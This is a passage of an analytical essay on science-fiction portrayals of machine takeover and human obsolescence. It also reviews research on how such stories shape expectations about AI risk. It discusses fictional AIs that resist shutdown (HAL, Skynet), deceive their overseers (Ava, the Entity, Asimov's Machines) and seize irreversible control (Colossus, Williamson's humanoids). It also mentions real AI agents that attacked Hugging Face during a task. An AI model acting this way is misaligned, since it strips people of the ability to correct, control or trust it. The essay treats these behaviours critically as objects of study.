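# Machine superiority and human obsolescence in science fiction, and what these stories do to expectations about AI risk

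## Machine superiority in fiction and the question of its influence

Science fiction has described machines that surpass human beings for more than 150 years. In some stories the machines kill or enslave their makers, as in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) and the film *The Terminator* (1984). In others they look after people until people have nothing left to do, refuse to fight human wars, or carry on civilisation after humanity has gone. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now an industry, and researchers, company heads and governments argue openly about whether it could end human control of the world. Most people who hear that argument have probably already met the idea in a film or novel. Scholars disagree about how this affects them. Some think the stories mislead people about the real technology, some think they give useful warning, and some doubt that they change many minds.

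*Human obsolescence* is the condition in which machines do everything that matters better than people, so nobody needs human work, judgement or existence any longer. *Superintelligence* means a machine intelligence far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. An *AI takeover* happens when control over the human future passes from people to machines, by force or gradually. *Existential risk from AI* is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A takeover could leave everybody alive and comfortable and still be an existential catastrophe if people could never get control back.

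Stories about thinking machines are much older than science fiction. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) traces them to Homer's *Iliad*, where the smith god Hephaestus has golden attendants with minds and voices, and to the legend of Talos, a bronze automaton that threw stones at invaders of Crete. Medieval rumour held that the scholar Roger Bacon had a bronze head that could answer any question. These machines serve, guard or frighten, but none of them belongs to a line that improves from one generation to the next, an idea for which writers needed a theory of evolution.

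### Butler's argument

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, connected machines with evolution four years after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. On 13 June 1863 he published *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, as a letter signed "Cellarius".

Butler starts by observing that machinery had advanced much faster than animals and plants, going from the lever to the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern*. He therefore treats machines as a new kingdom of nature, which follows the animal kingdom as the animal kingdom followed the vegetable. He argues that machines develop through their usefulness to people, as living things develop through natural selection. Small watches, for instance, descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day make clocks extinct.

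Butler concludes that people are breeding their own successors. Every year people give machines more power and more capacity to regulate themselves, and he expects this self-regulation to become for machines what intellect has been for humans. He predicts that people will eventually be the inferior race, including in character, since machines feel no envy, greed or guilt.

Butler expects machines to gradually gain power over people without any battle, because people will depend on them and more will spend their days tending them or their working lives improving them. When the process is complete, people will be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler thinks this may well be pleasant. Owners mostly treat their animals kindly, and machines will have a strong reason to do the same, because they will need humans to feed them, repair them and build new ones.

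Most of the letter's reassurance depends on that last reason, which Butler partly withdraws. He notes that machines already help to make machines and may eventually develop reproductive organs. They would then no longer need people, leaving only the comparison with livestock to reassure the reader. Butler jokes that meat-eating has added to the happiness of the lower animals, which isn't reassuring.

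Butler ends by calling for war to the death against every machine. He treats any objection that this is impossible as proof that human servitude has already begun. This is the weakest part of his argument, because a society can depend on something without being ruled by it. No country could give up farming, for example, but that doesn't mean its crops rule it. To get from dependence to rule, Butler needs machines to have purposes of their own. He infers those purposes from their "self-acting power" and asserts, without supporting argument, that no philosophic mind could doubt the outcome.

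Butler's newspaper letter later grew into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and he recalled in a preface that it was the first part of the book he wrote. The novel is a satire about a traveller in a hidden country whose people once read a treatise much like the letter, believed it, and destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. The treatise's fictional author answers the objection that machines are not conscious by pointing out that molluscs have little consciousness either, yet more conscious creatures have since evolved. Butler also includes an opponent who argues that machines are extra limbs, as when a man with a spade lengthens his forearm. On that view, a better machine makes a better human being, and the question of whether machines will succeed humans does not arise. Readers have variously taken the book as a joke about Darwin, a joke about industry and a serious forecast.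 The computing pioneer Alan Turing later invoked it when he discussed machines taking control.

### Four hopes and the fears that come with them

Butler portrayed comfort and subjection together. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge, finds the same kind of pairing on a much larger scale. It surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorts what they express into four hopes, each with a corresponding fear.

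The hope for *immortality* is that AI will cure disease and lengthen life, perhaps without limit. The matching fear is *inhumanity*, because a person who replaces enough of the body to go on living may end up more machine than human. *Ease* is freedom from drudgery, and it turns into *obsolescence* when people freed from work by machines find that nobody needs them. *Gratification* is the use of AI to satisfy desires, including for company. It leads to *alienation*, in which people prefer perfect artificial friends to one another. *Dominance* is power over enemies through intelligent weapons, and the matching fear is an *uprising*, in which the weapons turn on the people who built them.

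Cave and Dihal explain the pairing of hopes and fears in terms of control. People hope for or fear the same capacity depending on whether they remain in charge of it. In a summary of a lecture on the subject, Dihal argues that a machine needs humanlike qualities to fulfil the hopes, and that those qualities also give it the autonomy to choose otherwise.

This fits stories of uprising very well and stories of obsolescence less well. In a story of obsolescence, the machine does exactly what people asked, and the loss comes from its success. Alienation works in the same way, since people prefer the artificial friend because it is obliging. Control can therefore fail because a machine stops obeying, or because it obeys so well that people lose the ability, or the wish, to manage without it. Butler's letter is about the second kind of failure, while most famous films are about revolt.

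Some independent evidence supports the emphasis on control. The Royal Society describes an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI. Participants in the society's workshops also concluded that whether people saw the technology as good or bad depended largely on how much control they felt they had over it.

The division into hopes and fears describes what storytellers offer better than it describes how audiences respond. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal presented all eight ideas to a nationally representative British sample of 1,078 people, excluding those who had never heard of AI. Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Dominance, nominally a hope, worried 34% and excited 17%, while gratification worried 30% and excited 11%. Obsolescence was the best known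 of the eight, with 55% having heard of it, and it tied with alienation for the highest level of concern, at 51%. The researchers acknowledge that their wording makes this comparison less clear, because the statement about obsolescence mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs.

### What happens to humanity in AI films

Cave and Dihal's categories do not show how common each kind of story is. Andrew Maynard, who studies the social effects of new technologies, tried to count them for films. In *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think* (2026), he assembled 169 films in which AI is central to the plot, dating from 1927 to 2026 and covering 31 countries and 21 languages. He classed 32% of them as dystopian. He classed another 22% as "continuation", meaning the present with AI added and the structure of the world unchanged, and 12% as "protopian", meaning life gradually improves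 without ever becoming perfect.

Maynard concludes from these figures that most AI films are not dystopian, which is true on his definitions but depends heavily on them. He defines a dystopia as a worse world in which humans are still the protagonists and the ones who suffer. He puts films in which something else takes humanity's place into two other categories. In *supersession*, machines defeat, displace or exterminate people, and the film presents this as a loss. In *inheritance*, machines or other synthetic beings carry on human civilisation or memory, and the film presents them as welcome heirs. In both categories the future no longer belongs to humans, and they differ only in how the film presents this.

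A film that ends with machines victorious over a ruined humanity can therefore fall outside the 32%. Supersession and inheritance together account for at most 34% of the collection, because they share that remaining third with utopias and two categories for films that leave the future divided or unresolved. The share of films with a grim future for humanity includes both dystopia and supersession, so it is higher than Maynard's headline figure.

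Maynard also reports that the dystopian share of films has fallen over the century, and that American films are the least dystopian among the five countries and regions he compares. He cautions that the coding is subjective and that another viewer might sort the films differently. He did the work with Claude Code, an AI programming tool that he calls a "not-always-reliable research assistant". He checked the result for robustness and released the data, but he does not consider it a publication-quality study.

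The most serious limitation for studying influence is that every film counts equally, so a blockbuster weighs as much as an obscure independent production. In *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, Valdivia Alonso (2026) instead included only films with at least 200,000 votes on the film database IMDb. He connects the live-action dystopias among them with pessimistic public visions of technology, but his sample of nine films is too small for percentages. The total number of AI films is also uncertain. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) searched the same database for every film dealing with AI and found 113, well short of Maynard's 169. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* used a computer model to identify AI characters in more than 24,000 Wikipedia plot summaries. Each method uses different criteria for what to count, and none measures how the films affect audiences.

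### How researchers can study influence

A story influences people if it leads them to believe, feel or do something they otherwise would not have. Many writers assume that AI stories do this. The Royal Society states flatly that fictional and non-fictional narratives affect the real world, but its report summarises expert discussions, and its case studies of nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change deal mainly with non-fiction. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, propose that media framing is one of several influences on perceptions of AI, along with people's knowledge of it and their proximity to it. Bode (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, is more cautious, writing that scholars have catalogued the stories but know relatively little about whether the stories change the perceptions of different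 publics.

The film's influence is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same person both after seeing it and without having seen it. Researchers have four ways to work around this, but all of them are imperfect.

The easiest method is to ask a large number of people what they watch and what they fear, and look for a correlation. This can show that the two go together in a whole population, but a *selection effect* may explain the pattern, because people who already distrust machines may choose films about murderous ones. Other differences between people also complicate the comparison. In the British survey by Cave and colleagues, 48% of men had heard the uprising story, against 39% of women, so any comparison between people who know the story and people who don't is partly a comparison between men and women.

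An experiment deals with selection by randomly assigning people to watch either a film about hostile AI or something else, then comparing their answers. A difference larger than chance would produce must come from the viewing, but the experiment cannot easily show whether it lasts. The difference may reflect *priming*, in which bringing a subject to mind just before a question shifts the answer briefly without changing the person's settled opinion. Asking again some weeks later helps to distinguish priming from a lasting change. There is also no clean comparison group, because people in both groups have already spent their lives among robot films. The experiment therefore measures only the effect of one more story.

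Interviews can capture what a questionnaire misses, such as the images people use and the reasons they give. But people don't reliably know where their opinions came from. When Cave and colleagues asked respondents to explain AI in their own words, a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, and only 14 people mentioned fiction. The answers are consistent with respondents getting the idea of robots from films and forgetting the source, but they may also have got it from news reports about factories.

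The historical record of speeches, memoirs, company documents and laws can show that a particular scientist or minister knew a particular story and invoked it before a decision. It is the only one of the four methods that covers the few people whose decisions matter most. However, it cannot show what would have happened without the story. People also cite famous films to illustrate views they already hold, so a reference to *The Terminator* in a speech is weak evidence that the film led to the speech.

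Researchers also have to decide whether they are looking for effects on *expectation*, what a person thinks likely to happen, or on *imagination*, what a person is able to picture at all. In the British survey, 44% had heard that computers might become more powerful than people, while 30% rated this as likely. Only 13% had heard the idea that AI might make people more machine than human. A film could introduce people to a new possibility without changing any of their probability estimates, or it could make one danger so vivid that they overlook others. Cave and colleagues worry about the second effect, with gun-carrying robots drawing attention away from the duller problem of biased algorithms. Researchers who ask only how likely a catastrophe is would miss both effects. To detect them, they have to ask people to describe in their own words how things might go wrong, and see what the answers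 leave out.

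## Stories in which machines destroy or rule humanity

Butler expected machines to take over without a battle, but in most of the famous stories since his time there is one. The reasons for it vary. The machines may object to being servants, carry out an order in a way nobody intended, or defend themselves against people who want to switch them off. Each reason implies a different mistake by the builders, so people who take these stories as warnings will draw different lessons from them.

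### Servants who reject their masters

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. His Robots are made of artificial flesh, not metal, and can pass for people. In the abridged English version (*R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, 1923), the factory manager Harry Domin explains that an engineer called young Rossum designed them to be the cheapest possible workers. He left out happiness, piano playing and everything else that did not help with the job. A Robot sells for $150, replaces two and a half workmen and costs less than a cent an hour to run, including food.

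Domin hopes to abolish poverty. He promises that within ten years goods will have practically no price and people will live only to perfect themselves. Ten years later, American workers have revolted and smashed Robots, people have armed the Robots against the workers, and governments have bought Robots and used them as soldiers in many wars. A newspaper reports that Robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians and, in larger type, that another week has passed without a recorded birth.

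In *R.U.R.*, human births have stopped. Dr Gall, who runs the factory's experiments, says that people are becoming superfluous because there are so many Robots, almost as if nature had taken offence, but he offers no biological cause. Universities have petitioned for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies and manufacturers want more workers. Nobody dares to propose stopping production altogether, because the public would stone anyone who did. Gall says all this before anyone on the island has seen the Robots' order to kill. Human obsolescence therefore comes before the massacre, which kills a species that scientists already expect to die out.

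The revolt has a separate cause. Helena, who came to the island to liberate the Robots, persuaded Gall to make a few hundred of them more human, hoping they would understand people and stop hating them. One of the altered Robots, Radius, smashes statues and refuses to work. He tells Helena that people are weaker and less skilled than Robots and do nothing but give orders. When she offers to put him in charge of other Robots, he replies that he wants to be "master over people". The Robots' international organisation then orders its members to kill all humans, preserve the factories and railways, and go back to work.

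The Robots in *R.U.R.* revolt partly to avenge their servitude, but they also resent taking orders from people they consider inferior. Radius doesn't complain of cruelty, and the Robots' manifesto describes humans as parasites on stronger and more intelligent beings. Kinder treatment might therefore not have satisfied the Robots.

The humans have only the inventor's manuscript to bargain with. Robots cannot have children, and nobody can manufacture more of them without it. The managers decide to trade it for safe passage, but then learn that Helena burned it that morning, hoping to close the factory. The Robots storm the house and kill everyone except Alquist, an elderly builder, whom Radius spares because he works with his hands.

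A year later the Robots have mined a billion tons of coal and have no room left for everything they have made, but nobody is left to use it. Eight million of them have died, and within 20 years none will remain. They beg Alquist for the formula, which he doesn't know. When he asks why they destroyed humanity, Radius tells him that anyone who wants to be human must slaughter and dominate, and that he should read history. At the end of the play, two Robots, Primus and a second Helena, each offer to die in the other's place. Alquist lets them go and calls them Adam and Eve.

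During the siege, the managers argue about whose fault the revolt is. Gall blames his own alterations, and Alquist blames the pursuit of profit and progress. Busman, the business manager, replies that Gall altered only about one Robot in a million. He blames the number of Robots, which customers determined through their orders. His argument better explains why the revolt succeeds than why it starts, since a few hundred discontented Robots are enough to lead the rest. But it is also the most troubling explanation, because the customers did nothing unusual. Čapek was less interested in the machines than his critics were. Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* quotes his reply to a public discussion in London, where he said he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". Some critics accordingly read the work as a play about labour.

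### Orders carried out in ways nobody intended

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives a computer irreversible control of the country's nuclear weapons, believing that a machine without emotions will keep the peace better than a president. In the film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the computer sits inside the Rocky Mountains with its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat. These defenses are meant to stop enemies from disabling it, but they also stop its designer, Charles Forbin.

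Colossus first announces that there is another system, a Soviet defence computer called Guardian, and asks for a link to it. The two machines start with simple multiplication and soon exchange mathematics that no human can follow. The American and Soviet leaders become frightened and cut the link, so each computer fires a missile at the other's country. The leaders restore the link, and in the film Colossus then intercepts the missile heading for Texas, but the other missile destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town.

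When Forbin's colleagues try to overload Colossus during a routine test, it has the programmers responsible shot. The two governments also start secretly replacing the triggers in their warheads, but Colossus has been watching and detonates two missiles to punish them, killing thousands. In a worldwide broadcast it offers humanity either a peace of plenty or "the peace of unburied dead". It tells Forbin that people will eventually love it. In the film he answers "Never!", while Jones's novel ends with a less certain "Never?"

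Colossus prevents war, as it was built to do. Its builders wanted peace under their own governments, but they instructed it only to keep the peace. Anyone who counts only lives might take its side, since a full nuclear war would have killed far more people than Colossus does. The case against it is that people can never again decide anything important for themselves. Jones complicates this in his sequels, in which Martians get Colossus disabled because they want half of the Earth's oxygen. Taking it would kill nearly a quarter of humanity, so the dictator may also have been people's best protection.

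In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which the director Stanley Kubrick developed with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship with two astronauts awake and three in hibernation. HAL knows that the mission is to investigate signs of alien intelligence, but the two awake astronauts do not. HAL reports a fault in a part of the antenna, and the astronauts find nothing wrong with it. They shut themselves in a pod, where HAL can't hear them, and discuss disconnecting it, but it reads their lips. HAL kills one astronaut outside the ship, switches off life support for the three in hibernation, and refuses to let the last man, Dave Bowman, back in. Bowman enters through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory piece by piece until it stops. The usual explanation for HAL's behaviour is that its orders conflicted.

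Kubrick's film never explains why HAL makes its first mistake. In the novel, Clarke attributes the breakdown to the strain of hiding the voyage's purpose from the crew, although HAL's designers had built it to give information without distortion. On this account, the human error was giving HAL an instruction it could not reconcile with its basic design, combined with everyone's confidence that a HAL computer never makes mistakes.

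HAL gives a different reason for locking Bowman out, saying that the mission is too important for Bowman to jeopardise. Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow play the clip in *Cineplexity*, a film discussion on the American broadcaster NPR. ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026), a guide to films and television about AI, nevertheless describes HAL as killing the astronauts "maliciously". HAL is polite throughout and expresses no hatred of anyone. The audience may therefore be supplying some of the malice that critics accuse such films of teaching.

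### Machines that defend themselves

HAL starts killing only after it learns that the astronauts may disconnect it. The defence computer Skynet does not have this motive in James Cameron's original film *The Terminator* (1984). Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, says that Skynet became intelligent, saw all people as a threat and decided on extermination "in a microsecond". *The Terminator* has nevertheless become the standard example of a machine that fights back against being switched off.

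The attempt to switch Skynet off comes from the sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). The military has removed human decisions from nuclear defence, and Skynet learns rapidly and becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet fires missiles at Russia because it expects the Russian counterattack to kill its enemies at home. ABC News combines the two films in its summary, but responsibility for the attack differs between them. Skynet attacks in the original because of what it thinks people might do, whereas in the sequel it responds to something they have done, after they gave it the means to retaliate.

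In *The Terminator* (1984), human survivors defeat the AI Skynet. As a last resort, it sends a human-looking killing machine back in time to murder Sarah Connor before she can give birth to their leader. Sarah crushes the machine in a hydraulic press and drives away pregnant, expecting the war to come. In the sequel, she helps destroy the research that would have led to Skynet, which leaves the future uncertain.

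By the time *The Matrix* (1999) begins, machines have long been in charge. Most people believe they live in an ordinary city at the end of the twentieth century, while their bodies lie in pods and supply the machines with energy. Morpheus, a rebel leader, says that nobody knows which side attacked first, but that humans darkened the sky to shut the machines down, because they ran on sunlight. The machines then turned to human bodies for energy. Brumfiel, a science correspondent, complains in the NPR discussion that using people for energy makes no sense thermodynamically, because a person must consume more energy in food than the machines could get back.

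The machines in *The Matrix* want power and survival. Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulation, hates human beings and calls them a disease, but this can't be the machines' general policy, since they need people alive. By the end of the film, the hacker Neo can bend the rules of the simulation and destroy Smith, but the machines still rule, and Neo wins only a truce in the third film. *The Animatrix* (2003), a collection of animated shorts, adds a backstory in which a household robot kills the owner who planned to scrap it, and humans later make war on a nation of robots. The series therefore contains both a servants' revolt and a struggle against being shut down.

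*Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) move the struggle onto the internet. American intelligence plants an early version of an AI, later known as the Entity, on a Russian submarine to sabotage it. The AI escapes control and tricks the crew into sinking their vessel. It then spreads through the world's computers, where it can falsify records, images and voices, so officials can't trust anything they see on a screen. It wants to keep everyone away from the wreck, which holds the source code that could be used against it. Governments make this easier because each would rather own the Entity than destroy it.

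In the second film the Entity takes over one country's nuclear arsenal after another. It plans to wipe out humanity and survive in a secure archive in South Africa. The spy Ethan Hunt and his team turn the archive into a trap and confine the Entity to a small storage device, which Hunt keeps. The Entity's early behaviour is the most up to date in any of these works, since it relies on deception and human helpers instead of robots. Its final plan is much less convincing, because the films barely explain why something with so much control over people would want them all dead.

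### What each motive implies about prevention

A servants' revolt requires machines that care about status, or at least about how people treat them. If that is the danger, builders could treat machines fairly or avoid making any that can feel resentment. Čapek is sceptical about good intentions. Helena, out of kindness, makes some of the Robots more human, and one of them leads the attack. Domin, more cynically, plans "National Robots", with a different colour and language for each country, and intends to stir up hatred between them so that they never unite against people. The revolt reaches the island before he can try this.

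A machine doesn't need to dislike anyone or feel fear to defend itself, because it can't finish its task once somebody switches it off. Researchers now call the general form of this argument *instrumental convergence*. HAL fits it better than Skynet does, since HAL has a mission that disconnection would interrupt, while Cameron gives Skynet no clear purpose beyond survival. The practical lesson is that people should make sure they can switch a machine off before they give it control of anything dangerous. Skynet's operators would have had no control over it even if they had left it running, though *Terminator 2* could leave viewers thinking that the operators' panic was the mistake.

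Colossus would be dangerous even if it had no interest in its own survival, as long as it could enforce its instruction. Making it more reliable or intelligent wouldn't help, because it would only enforce the same peace more efficiently. Its builders needed to give it a better instruction, or keep the ability to change the one they had given. Brumfiel sees something similar in the anxiety about current AI, which he thinks is largely about unintended consequences. He mentions the AI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026 while working on a task, and says nobody told them to do it that way.

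These explanations aren't exclusive, and HAL's behaviour fits two of them. But they don't explain why people give machines so much power. In most of these stories, the reason is competition. Čapek's governments buy Robot soldiers because other governments have them, and the Cold War produces both Colossus and Guardian. Brumfiel compares this to real nuclear weapons, whose makers, he says, knew they were a bad idea but feared somebody else would build them first. Competition explains the handover better than stupidity does, because each government can act sensibly and together they can still make things worse. It doesn't explain HAL, which controls the ship because the people in charge trust its record.

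### What drama demands

Screenwriters also have practical reasons for how their machines behave. They usually want a villain the audience can see, enough conflict to fill two hours, and heroes who have some chance of winning, none of which a superintelligent computer provides by itself.

Films usually represent a hostile computer through a character who acts for it. Skynet hardly appears in *The Terminator*, and most people remember the killing machine it sends, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger. Agent Smith has the same role in *The Matrix*. The Entity has no body, so the *Mission: Impossible* films supply Gabriel, a human assassin whom Hunt can chase and fight. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Kubrick represents HAL with only a red camera lens and the calm voice of the actor Douglas Rain. Representatives in human form tend to have human motives, as Smith does when he talks about his disgust.

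The long war is harder to justify. Skynet decides humanity's fate in a microsecond, then spends decades fighting survivors in the ruins and loses. An intelligence that can build robot armies and a time machine should be able to kill the few people left. The film's plot depends on their survival, though, because one of them is the soldier sent back in time.

Heroes can fight back because the machine has a weakness that a small group can exploit. Bowman can reach HAL's memory by hand, and Hunt can recover the Entity's source code. The animated comedy *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021) makes fun of this convention. A phone assistant called Pal sends robots to capture humanity, but they short-circuit because they can't tell whether the Mitchell family's pet is a dog, a pig or a loaf of bread.

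Some stories do without these conventions. In *R.U.R.* most of the war happens offstage. The managers relax when they see the mail boat arriving exactly on schedule, which they take as proof that human civilisation has survived, but the Robots have taken the boat and are even more punctual than people. The humans on the island never have a realistic chance, since Robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. There is no war in Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), in which satellites join the world's telephone exchanges into something like a brain. By the time engineers decide to shut the satellites down, the satellites have stopped responding to commands.

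Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) also has a machine villain, but it offers no hope. A computer called AM, formed from three countries' military machines, has killed everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. The narrator's only victory is the mercy killing of the other four. AM is far more malicious than Skynet, so a story with a bleaker ending doesn't always have a more realistic machine.

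In *Ex Machina* (2014), a wealthy search engine founder builds Ava, a robot with a woman's face, and invites a young programmer to test her. She wins the programmer's trust, uses it to escape, and leaves him locked in the building to die. The film has no army or war, and Ava misleads him with her expressive face. Brumfiel finds it the most frightening of the films he discusses, because viewers realise in the last moments that they never knew what Ava was thinking. She may have hated her captors or simply wanted to get out.

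Films in which the machine wins can draw audiences. *Ex Machina*, in which the machine escapes, had a budget of about $15 million and earned more than twice that. *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which the machine also wins, cost $2 million and earned about $309,000 in the cinemas that the trade paper *Variety* tracked, but the studio first opened it without publicity, and it had no major star.

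## Stories in which machines care for people until people have nothing left to do

Colossus tells Forbin that people will eventually love it. In another group of stories, people do love the machines, or at least have few complaints, because the machines feed, house and entertain them and ask for little in return. The fear in these stories is what Cave and Dihal call obsolescence, but the writers differ about what people lose. E. M. Forster's characters lose the ability to survive without the machine, Kurt Vonnegut's lose their self-respect, and Iain M. Banks suspects that people would lose nothing they should want back.

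### Dependence

In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), people live underground, each alone in a small room. They press buttons for food, music, a bath, or a conversation with someone on the other side of the world. Vashti, who lectures on music from her armchair, is content. When her son Kuno asks her to visit, she gets as far as the tunnel outside her door, becomes frightened, and tells him she is ill. Kuno telegraphs her doctor, and an apparatus drops from the ceiling to treat her. She eventually crosses the world to see him, and his room is exactly like hers.

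Kuno exercises until he is strong enough to climb an old shaft to the surface, where the Machine's repair equipment catches him and drags him back. Vashti pities him but is ashamed of having such a son. Their society has started to breed people to suit the Machine, and it kills babies who look likely to grow up strong because a strong person would be unhappy in a small room.

Then gasping sounds interrupt the music, the bathwater starts to smell and the beds stop arriving. People complain about each fault and then get used to it. Forster never explains why the Machine fails, as Editor Eric's review, *The Machine Stops*, points out, but he does explain why nobody can repair it. Each worker knows only one part, nobody alive understands the whole, and eventually the repair equipment needs repair too. When the Machine stops, everyone underground dies, and only the people Kuno saw living on the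 surface are left to start again.

The website HiLobrow's introduction to Forster's story compares it to the animated film *WALL-E* (2008). In the film, people have spent 700 years on a starship run by Buy n Large, a corporation that had helped to bury the Earth in rubbish. They float in reclining chairs, staring at screens, and have lost so much bone that they can barely stand. The head of the company secretly ordered the autopilot never to go home when he thought the clean-up had failed. When a robot brings a living plant aboard, the captain wants to return but the autopilot refuses, so the captain struggles to his feet and switches it off.

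The film is much more hopeful than Forster about how quickly people could recover. After seven centuries of idleness, the captain can stand up as soon as he has a reason to, whereas most of Forster's characters would die on the surface. In both stories, dependence is dangerous because the machine eventually fails or follows an outdated order, so someone could reply that a better machine would solve the problem.

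### The perfect servants

Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands", about machines superior to people, appeared in Astounding Science Fiction in 1947, two years after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He later said he was thinking about inventions that people develop with the best intentions but with disastrous results.

Underhill sells household androids in the small town of Two Rivers and is behind with his payments. The androids are huge and clumsy, and they can't recharge their own batteries. Walking home one day, he finds a new showroom full of small, graceful black robots called humanoids, whose motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". One of them greets him by name, offers his wife a free trial, and says it is time to discuss closing his business, because his androids can't compete.

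The humanoids begin by serving people. They charge nothing and do every job better than a person, so they soon replace the police officers, the bank tellers and Underhill. Customers accept them without being forced. The sales booklet shows a woman toiling at a stove, a typewriter and a factory machine, and then enjoying herself while a humanoid does the work. Underhill sighs when he sees it, because his own firm has nothing so persuasive.

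The humanoids also guard people from harm, and their directive sets no lower limit on what counts as harm. Knives can cut people, cars can crash and football can break boys' legs, so the humanoids forbid all three to everyone, whereas an anxious parent might sensibly forbid any one of them to a small child. On the first evening Underhill enjoys mending a screen door with a hammer and nails, but people soon can't do jobs like that for themselves.

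The Kirkus review of *The Humanoids* describes a ban on anything dangerous, exciting or new, but people also give up things the humanoids still allow. The humanoids stop scientific research because laboratories are dangerous, while scholarship dies out because the machines can already answer any question. Underhill's daughter Gay, whose parents had struggled to pay for her music lessons, is still allowed to practise, but she gives up because she'll never play as well as a humanoid and no longer sees the point.

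The humanoids count unhappiness as harm too, so they decide that anyone who complains about them needs treatment. If nothing gentler works, they operate on the brain. Because they treat every complaint as a symptom, no complaint can show them that they have made a mistake.

Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. One of his earlier discoveries had led to a war that destroyed his planet, so he designed the humanoids so that people could not interfere with them, and they are now spreading to every inhabited world. He and Underhill try to destroy the machinery that controls the humanoids from a distance, but fail. The humanoids then operate on Sledge, who wakes up happy. They say a brain tumour had made him believe he was their creator, as Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands* recounts. On the drive home, Underhill hurriedly assures the humanoid beside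 him that he is happy too and won't need an operation, then sits with folded hands because he has nothing left to do.

The directive includes obedience, but Sledge never made obedience outrank protection. An order to go away would expose people to harm, so the humanoids ignore it. One remedy would be to let people change the directive, but Sledge had a good reason not to. He had seen what people did with his last invention, and anyone able to change the directive could have turned the humanoids into an army. Williamson lets him choose only between a machine that people could misuse and one that they could never correct.

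Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* contrasts the humanoids with the older plot in which creations turn on their makers, a fear that Isaac Asimov named the "Frankenstein complex". Libertarians have liked the story for a different reason. After it won a libertarian award for classic fiction in 2018, Stoddard wrote an appreciation titled *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*. A 2007 newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society suggests that readers could easily take the humanoids for liberals who wrap everything in red tape for other people's good. That reading fits the ending much better than the beginning, where the humanoids arrive as a private company offering a free trial and no law obliges anybody to accept. Williamson himself traced the story to his childhood, when his mother, frightened by the dangers of a remote Mexican ranch, kept him in a crib for too long. He remembered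 feeling trapped by people he couldn't hate because he loved them.

Williamson expanded the story into a novel, *The Humanoids* (1949), in which people fight back with psychic powers. The Libertarian Futurist Society attributes this to his editor, John W. Campbell, who wanted humanity to have a chance, though giving it one required powers outside known physics.

### Help that nobody notices

Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) appeared in the same magazine three years later, and its machines are more tactful. Asimov's robots must obey three laws, the first of which forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. By 2052, four Machines manage the economies of the world's four regions, and war and hunger have ended. But Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, has noticed small errors, such as slight unemployment in one place and too much steel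 in another, and the Machines won't explain them.

The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. Members of an organisation hostile to the Machines have been ignoring the Machines' advice. The Machines allow for this and arrange minor business failures so that these members lose their influence. They have extended the first law from individual people to humanity as a whole, and they protect themselves because humanity would suffer without them. They keep this secret because the truth would hurt people's pride, which would also be a harm.

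Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because people were always at the mercy of the weather, war and economic forces they didn't understand. Nobody used to steer the world economy, as she says, but people could study it, argue about it and vote out a government that managed it badly. Under the Machines, anyone who organises against them loses his position and never learns why. Nobody can check whether the Machines are right, because they have become too complicated for any human to understand.

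Most people would choose Asimov's future over Williamson's. Asimov's characters still run companies and dig canals, and they feel useful. Their work and sense of usefulness also make the loss of control much harder to detect, and only two people in the story ever discuss it.

### The loss of standing

In Vonnegut's first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), everybody knows who has lost out to the machines. While American workers were away fighting a war, managers learned to run the factories without them, and didn't need them back afterwards. Engineers recorded a skilled machinist's movements on tape, and the tape now runs the lathes. Anyone who can't do a job better than a machine must join either the army or a public works corps, whose members call themselves the Reeks and Wrecks. These people have houses, appliances and health insurance, but no reason to think that anybody needs them.

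Engineers can lose their jobs too. One invents a gadget that does his work, and his employer promptly dismisses him. Paul Proteus, who manages the factory in the town of Ilium, becomes the figurehead of a revolt in which crowds smash machines all over town. By the next day, some of the rebels are repairing a broken soft drinks machine, partly for the pleasure of being good at something, and Vonnegut leaves little doubt that people will rebuild the machines they destroyed.

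A guaranteed income wouldn't satisfy these people, because they already have the equivalent. But their misery may depend on living in a country that still ranks everyone by occupation and test scores. Many retired people do no paid work and don't feel worthless. A society in which nobody had to earn a living might find other ways to give people status, and Banks tried to imagine such a society.

### The Culture

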